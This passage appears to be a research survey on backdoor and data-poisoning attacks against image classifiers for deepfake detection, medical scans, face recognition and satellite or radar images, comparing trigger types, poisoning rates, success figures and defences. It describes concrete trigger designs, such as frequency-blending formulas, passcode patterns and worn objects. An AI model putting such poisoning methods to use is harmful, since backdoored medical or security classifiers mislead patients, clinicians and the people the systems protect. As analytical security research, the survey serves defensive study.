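Researchers developed most of these attacks on small pictures of digits, road signs and everyday objects. Classifiers for faces, medical scans or satellite images differ in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. They may have only two classes, few training images, or labels that only an expert can check. Their software often shrinks, compresses or recombines images. The pictures may come from a scanner or radar. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others.

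### Two classes instead of ten

Attacks that keep the correct labels should benefit most when there are few classes, because they poison only images from the target class. With two classes of equal size, those images make up half of the data.

Having few classes also makes any attack look more successful than it is. Suppose a trigger has no effect, and a model with K equally common classes makes mistakes at a rate e. The attack success rate, averaged over all possible target labels, is then

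e / (K − 1)

because the mistakes on each class are spread over K − 1 wrong labels. For a ten-class model with an 8% error rate, this is 0.9%. For a two-class model with a 15% error rate, it is 15%.

Deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or fake, are a good test. In *Where the Devil Hides*, Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) used 10,000 real and 10,000 fake faces, and added triggers to 10% of the real ones (5% of the whole set) without changing their labels. The attack succeeded if the detector classified a fake face with the trigger as real. Averaged over four detectors, the success rate was 96.0% for a blended picture, 93.0% for Barni's wave, 88.6% for the label-consistent attack and 65.7% for a plain patch. Clean accuracy was about 97% in every case.

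In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, the patch mostly failed on CIFAR-10 when the poisoned images had correct labels. It worked much better on fake-face detectors, likely because real and fake faces look so alike that a trigger is more useful for telling them apart. But its success rate varied between detectors, from 24.8% to 83.9%.

Ordinary mistakes can explain only about three percentage points of these success rates. But a visible pattern might also hide traces of the forgery, which would help a fake pass without any poisoning. The comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned detector to rule this out.

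Yuan and colleagues also built their own trigger, a faint pattern that a network generates from a secret passcode and the image. It succeeded 97.3% of the time on average in the same comparison. In separate tests with correct labels, patterns made from wrong passcodes worked at most 8.5% of the time. To make the detector this selective, they added patterns from ten other passcodes to half of the fake images, again with correct labels. The attacker therefore alters 1,000 real and 5,000 fake images, or 30% of the set, although the stated poisoning rate is 5%.

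### Detectors that make their own fakes

Some forgery detectors train only on real photographs. They make fakes during training by blending two faces, or two altered copies of one face, and learn to spot the seams. This should hinder every trigger family, because a fake made from a real face with a trigger carries nearly the same trigger but the opposite label.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, tested backdoor attacks on face-forgery detectors by adding triggers to 10% of the videos and leaving the labels unchanged. Xception learns from existing fakes, while SBI and Face X-ray generate their own. The table gives the percentage chance that a detector rates a fake with the trigger as more real than one without it, so 50 means the trigger has no effect.

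| Trigger | Xception | SBI | Face X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 62.3 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| Wave | 99.6 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Label-consistent | 100.0 | 61.6 | 58.3 |
| Trigger designed for this task | 99.7 | 84.5 | 79.8 |

Every older trigger was much weaker on the detectors that make their own fakes, and the patch had no useful effect. The protection was uneven, though, as the blended trigger scored 87.4 with SBI and 95.7 with Face X-ray on a second collection of videos.

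The trigger in the last row exploits a detail of how these detectors work. They shift one face slightly before blending it into the other, so Liang and colleagues looked for a pattern that no longer matches itself after a small shift. They trained a network to produce patterns δ with a large value of

‖K ⊗ δ‖₁

where K ⊗ δ compares each pixel with its neighbours, and the double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values. With a five-by-five window, the comparison multiplies the central pixel by 24 and subtracts the other 24 pixels. Inside a flat white square the result is zero, so a BadNets patch scores only near its edges. The measure favours fine detail, as the contrast measure in *Checkerboard* does, but for a different reason.

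### Labels that few people can check

Dirty-label attacks should gain most when labels are hard to check, because their main weakness is that a person can see the mistake. Anyone can spot a frog labelled "truck", but most people would miss a wrong diagnosis on an X-ray. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about deepfakes, which people struggle to tell from real faces. Across eight detectors, their passcode attack succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time with wrong labels and 90.1% to 97.7% with correct ones, so an attacker who expects wrong labels to go unnoticed has little reason to avoid them.

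People may still notice the trigger itself. Liang and colleagues showed 74 people fake faces with triggers and asked whether each picture had signs of manipulation. They answered yes for 88.3% of pictures with the wave, 82.0% with the blended picture, 79.7% with the label-consistent trigger, 64.9% with the patch and 37.4% with the new trigger. The participants saw no fakes without a trigger, so these figures include any forgery they noticed for other reasons, but the ranking is still informative. Barni and colleagues called the wave almost invisible on traffic signs, but smooth skin has little texture to hide it, and the wave in this test was stronger, at up to 40 brightness levels.

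### Small medical datasets

Hospitals often have few labelled images for a new task, which should hinder attacks that need many poisoned examples, particularly if the developer also freezes most of the network.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, studied four medical models related to the image-text model CLIP. Developers can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a short list of numbers placed before each class name. The tests used 32 training images per class, with 5% of the training set poisoned, which would be about three images in a two-class task.

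They compared several attacks on chest X-rays and tissue slides, taking the figures for the older attacks from *BAPLe* (2024), which introduced the prompt attack. When the poisoned images had wrong labels, the patch's success rate ranged from 15.1% to 100%. It was at least 94.2% on all three X-ray datasets with BioMedCLIP, but between 28.4% and 51.0% with another model, MedCLIP. The warp's success rate ranged from 18.5% to 59.9%. As with the frozen VGG-Face network, a trigger probably works only if the frozen layers already respond to it strongly enough.

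Some of the lower figures may not reflect a backdoor. On one pneumonia dataset, MedCLIP had a clean accuracy of 60.3% without poisoning, and the patch succeeded 37.3% of the time. With an error rate of 39.7%, ordinary mistakes alone would produce a success rate of about 40% in a two-class task, or 20% in a three-class one.

The prompt attack trains the prompt and a faint noise pattern together, and adds a visible patch. Its success rate ranged from 82.0% to 100%. Clean accuracy usually stayed close to normal, but on one X-ray dataset it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital with an unpoisoned model for comparison would probably reject the poisoned one. A shared prompt can also carry the backdoor to a different network. An attack prepared on MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but one prepared on BioMedCLIP worked much less well on MedCLIP.

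Having few training images can also help the defender. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) tested a patch attack on a face set with 500 people and only 14 images of each. The attack succeeded 83% of the time at first, but only 11% after Fine-Pruning and 3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the small number of images per person, which makes the network forget more easily.

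### When the attacker can poison thousands of scans

Larger medical datasets show how little the choice of trigger matters when the attacker has plenty of poisoned images. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They poisoned 10% of the training set, with wrong labels, and trained a full ResNet-50. The results, in per cent, were:

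| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.15 | not applicable |
| White six-by-six patch | 86.07 | 99.85 |
| Blended picture | 85.93 | 99.92 |
| Warp | 85.33 | 99.35 |
| FIBA | 85.43 | 99.53 |

FIBA is their own trigger, which changes an image's frequencies. The Fourier transform gives each wave in an image an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Phase carries most of the information about shapes, so FIBA leaves it alone. For the slowest waves, it mixes in the amplitudes of a second picture:

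A′ = (1 − α)A + αA_t

Here A is the amplitude in the original image, A_t is the amplitude in the trigger picture, and α was 0.15 for skin lesions. If one wave has an amplitude of 200 in the original image and 100 in the trigger picture, its new amplitude is 185, and its peaks don't move.

FIBA has the advantage of keeping the outlines of a lesion or organ intact, but it did not make the attack more successful on this classifier, because even the 2017 patch succeeded almost every time. The 25,331 images average about 3,200 per diagnosis, so poisoning 10% of the set could mean that nearly half the images with the target label are poisoned.

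Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) poisoned 40% of the training images in *Explainability Matters*, a study based on 112,120 chest X-rays. Their triggers were black squares one to four pixels wide. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6. The highest success rate during training was at least 99.9% for every size of square.

For comparison, a model trained without poisoning reached 57.4% on average by the same measure, with wide variation between runs. Taking the best result over many passes through the data evidently overstates the attack's success. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, the clean model's figure fell to 26.8%, while the poisoned models still reached at least 99.7%, so the backdoor was real. The lowest success rate during training rose sharply when the square was at least three pixels wide. A single black pixel could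 work, but less reliably.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

Missing a melanoma is worse than mistaking one harmless skin condition for another, but the usual attack success rate counts both errors equally. An attacker who wants one dangerous mistake should benefit from attacks that turn one source class into one target, such as the hidden-trigger attack or *Sleeper Agent*. Feng and colleagues instead trained a model to diagnose every skin lesion with the trigger as actinic keratosis. Their attack on kidney scans was closer to a targeted medical error, because it aimed to make a model mark tumour pixels as healthy organ. Neither experiment tested whether limiting the source class makes a medical attack easier.

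Chest X-rays add a complication because one patient can have several diseases. Nwadike and colleagues labelled the target disease as present and the other 13 as absent in their poisoned data. The same trigger can therefore make the classifier report a disease the patient doesn't have and miss others that the patient does have. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that someone might do this to commit insurance fraud or to get a company's product approved.

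They also propose using heat maps as a safeguard, to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. In their example, the highlighted area moved towards the trigger. A radiologist who saw the model relying on an odd spot might question its answer. This would help most with patches, since a wave or blended picture has no single spot to highlight. But an attacker can target the explanation too. *Birds look like cars* (2025) attacked a classifier designed to explain its decisions, using images of skin lesions and bone X-rays. One version of the attack aimed to disguise the change in the explanation. With four triggers placed in random corners, about 85% of triggered images changed the model's answer.

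### Shrinking, blurring and compression

Routine image processing should weaken small patches and fine patterns most. If software shrinks a scan from 1,024 pixels wide to 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 21 original ones, so a single black pixel on a background of brightness 128 darkens the new pixel by only about 6 levels. A broad blended picture or a change to the lowest frequencies would survive almost intact.

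Khan and colleagues blurred test images before giving them to models with a backdoored prompt. On the COVID X-ray dataset, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 59.9% with MedCLIP, but only from 100% to 91.4% with BioMedCLIP. Strong JPEG compression gave similar results. The blur probably removed much of the faint noise but left the 24-pixel-wide patch, and BioMedCLIP responds strongly to the patch alone.

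Compression doesn't always remove a faint pattern, though. The passcode trigger for deepfake detectors lost nearly all its effect under heavy blur but survived compression well. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict from a trigger's fine detail which kinds of processing it will withstand, and need to test each kind.

### Objects in front of a real camera

An attacker who has to stand in front of a camera can't add a wave pattern to the finished picture or blend a cartoon into it. Patch triggers suit this setting better because a person can wear a small object. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) also describes face-recognition attacks that use makeup as a trigger.

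Wenger and colleagues tested seven ordinary objects on ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. They started from three face-recognition networks and retrained the last two layers. Photographs of people wearing the object, labelled with the target's name, made up 25% of the whole training set. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
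| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

The unpoisoned models gave the target label 10% of the time, about as expected if one test photograph in ten shows the target person, so the high figures are due to the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy negligible, which is true for VGG16 with every object except earrings. But on DenseNet, clean accuracy fell from 100% to between 90% and 94% with five of the six other objects.

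Earrings failed because of where people wear them. Using software to move them onto the face raised their success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face cut their success rate from 99% to 81%, and the rate for a bandana fell from 98% to 72%. Maps of what the network relied on showed that it used mainly facial features and made little use of the edges of the picture. A trigger in the corner, which is standard on CIFAR-10, would therefore be a poor choice here.

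### Does a digital trigger stand in for a real one?

Wenger and colleagues used software to add sunglasses or a bandana to training photographs, then tested the models on people actually wearing them. The real objects worked about as well as edited ones. Chen and colleagues' glasses experiment mixed edited photographs with real ones, so this result is better evidence that an attacker can poison the training data with edited photographs alone. However, the test covered only two objects, both large.

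The attacker also doesn't need access to everyone's photographs. In another test, the dataset combined the ten volunteers with 65 public figures. The attacker could alter only the volunteers' images, and the target was one of the public figures. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and a bandana 98%, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%.

Sunglasses and bandanas worn as triggers still worked when images were blurred, compressed or noisy, even when this noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Smaller objects became less effective at roughly the same rate as the model lost accuracy. Abbasi and colleagues add that placement and viewpoint matter.

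### Real objects and correct labels

Attacks that use a real object as the trigger are much harder when the labels must stay correct. For *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), Dao, Le and colleagues collected 21,238 photographs of ten other volunteers. They first tried the simplest method, adding photographs of the target person in sunglasses under the correct name. They tested it on five pairs of people, with one person wearing the sunglasses and the other as the target. For four pairs the attack never worked, even with 10% of the target's images poisoned.

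The attack on the fifth pair succeeded 81.5% of the time. But even without poisoning, the model confused those two people 26.2% of the time when one wore sunglasses, probably because the target's own glasses looked similar. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that suits the target.

The researchers then used gradient matching, the method behind *Sleeper Agent*, which hides the trigger's effect in photographs that don't show the object. With 5% of the target's images altered by up to 16 levels per pixel value, the success rate ranged from 85.0% to 99.4% across the five pairs. With a limit of 8 levels, it ranged from 0% to 97.2%. This attacker also knows the design of the developer's network.

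The same method did poorly when the trigger was a tennis ball next to a cat, averaging at most 36.3% success. Sunglasses cover features that a network needs to recognise a face, while a ball leaves the cat in full view. With faces, success also depended on which two people were paired. Under the stricter limit, with 10% of the target's images poisoned, a face sticker worked 65.1% of the time for one pair and never for another.

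Real objects can also set off a backdoor by accident. When the trigger was a fake beard, similar-looking objects worn by the intended attacker set off the backdoor 50.8% of the time. The model misclassified other people wearing the real trigger as the target in 12.5% of images, though a change to the attack reduced this to 3.9%. When the trigger was sunglasses, look-alikes worked 0.7% of the time, which is closer to the earlier result from Chen and colleagues, where none of the wrong keys they tried worked.

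Zeng and colleagues reported earlier that their clean-label attack, Narcissus, also works in the physical world. Dao and colleagues object that the Narcissus paper describes the experiment in too little detail to support a firm conclusion. Narcissus also uses a specially designed pattern, which is easier to notice than sunglasses.

### Finding a worn trigger

Defences that look for a small or unusual pattern work poorly when the trigger is an everyday object. When Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their backdoored models, it detected 60% of those with dot-sticker triggers, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with tattoos or a bandana. Spectral Signatures found only about 40% of the poisoned photographs, and removing them reduced attack success by less than two percentage points.

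The same defence worked much better against one of Dao and colleagues' clean-label attacks. It found 97.3% of the poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to zero. Poisoned images can therefore be detected even when their labels are correct and the trigger is hidden.

A defender can instead test a model with a list of likely trigger objects. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) rank candidates such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method placed the real trigger in the top five 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. It can find only triggers that are on the list.

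### Patterns seen from above

Broad triggers should be more practical than worn objects for satellite images. An attacker who edits files can blend anything into a scene, but a physical trigger on the ground must be large enough to see from orbit.

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) identifies an experiment on land-use photographs as the first backdoor study of satellite images. The experiment used software to paste a white square 25 pixels wide into the image. A real square on the ground would have to be 7.5 metres wide if each pixel covered 30 centimetres, or 250 metres wide if each pixel covered 10 metres.

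Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, wanted something less conspicuous. A wavelet transform separates an image's broad shading from its fine detail. The simplest version replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average and three differences. The attack blends only the broad shading of a second picture into the original:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αk

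x and k are the averages from the original and the trigger picture. If a block of farmland averages 120, the trigger's block averages 60 and α is 0.1, the new average is 114. Every pixel in the block darkens by 6 levels, so the differences between pixels stay the same. Repeating the transform gives larger blocks and even smoother changes.

Each poisoned image had the label of the class after its true class in the list, so the model had to recognise both the scene and the trigger. Dräger and colleagues report high success on four datasets, covering both scene classification and pixel-by-pixel labelling. Because this trigger changes the shading of the entire image, an attacker could not reproduce it by placing an object on the ground.

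Radar gives an attacker a more practical physical tool, the corner reflector. This simple metal shape returns a strong echo, so it could serve as a radar version of a patch. *SAIPAS* (2025) studies reflectors placed on and around a vehicle to make a trained classifier misidentify it at test time. No training data is poisoned, so the attack shows only that reflectors can influence a classifier. *SAIPAS* also notes that people find radar images harder to interpret than ordinary photographs. This would help a backdoor attacker, because an inspector would be less likely to notice an extra bright spot or a wrong label.

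### The trigger families compared

The table brings together the main results. The percentages in the poisoned column refer to the whole training set unless it says otherwise.

| Trigger and labels | Task and source | How the trigger reached the test image | Poisoned | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, correct | Deepfakes, Yuan and colleagues | Software | 5% | 25–84 |
| Patch, wrong | Skin lesions, Feng and colleagues | Software | 10% | 99.9 |
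| Patch, wrong | X-rays and tissue, Khan and colleagues | Software | 5% | 15–100 |
| Blended, correct | Deepfakes, Yuan and colleagues | Software | 5% | 94–99 |
| Blended, wrong | Skin lesions, Feng and colleagues | Software | 10% | 99.9 |
| Label-consistent | Deepfakes, Yuan and colleagues | Software | 5% | 77–96 |
| Wave, correct | Deepfakes, Yuan and colleagues | Software | 5% | 88–97 |
| FIBA, wrong | Skin lesions, Feng and colleagues | Software | 10% | 99.5 |
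| FIBA, wrong | X-rays and tissue, Khan and colleagues | Software | 5% | 17–73 |
| Object on the face, wrong | Faces, Wenger and colleagues | Camera | 25% | 81–100 |
| Sunglasses, correct, hidden in training | Faces, Dao and colleagues | Camera | 5% of target class | 85–99 |

FIBA's results differ far more between the two medical studies than the results for the four triggers differ within the skin-lesion study. The amount of poisoned data and how much of the network the developer trains evidently matter at least as much as the type of trigger.

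Only the two face studies captured triggers with a real camera, and each used ten volunteers. Similarly, an attacker in a hospital would have to either get a mark through the scanner, which none of the medical experiments tested, or edit the file afterwards.

None of these studies documents an attack on a classifier in everyday use. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that poisoning a face-recognition system's training data is far from feasible, because attackers often don't know which system they face. It instead proposes tampering with the photographs that a system stores when people enrol. The objection applies most to an outsider attacking a finished commercial product. It applies less when a company buys its training data or pays crowdworkers to collect it. Wenger and colleagues imitated that situation by letting the attacker control only some of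 the people in the dataset.
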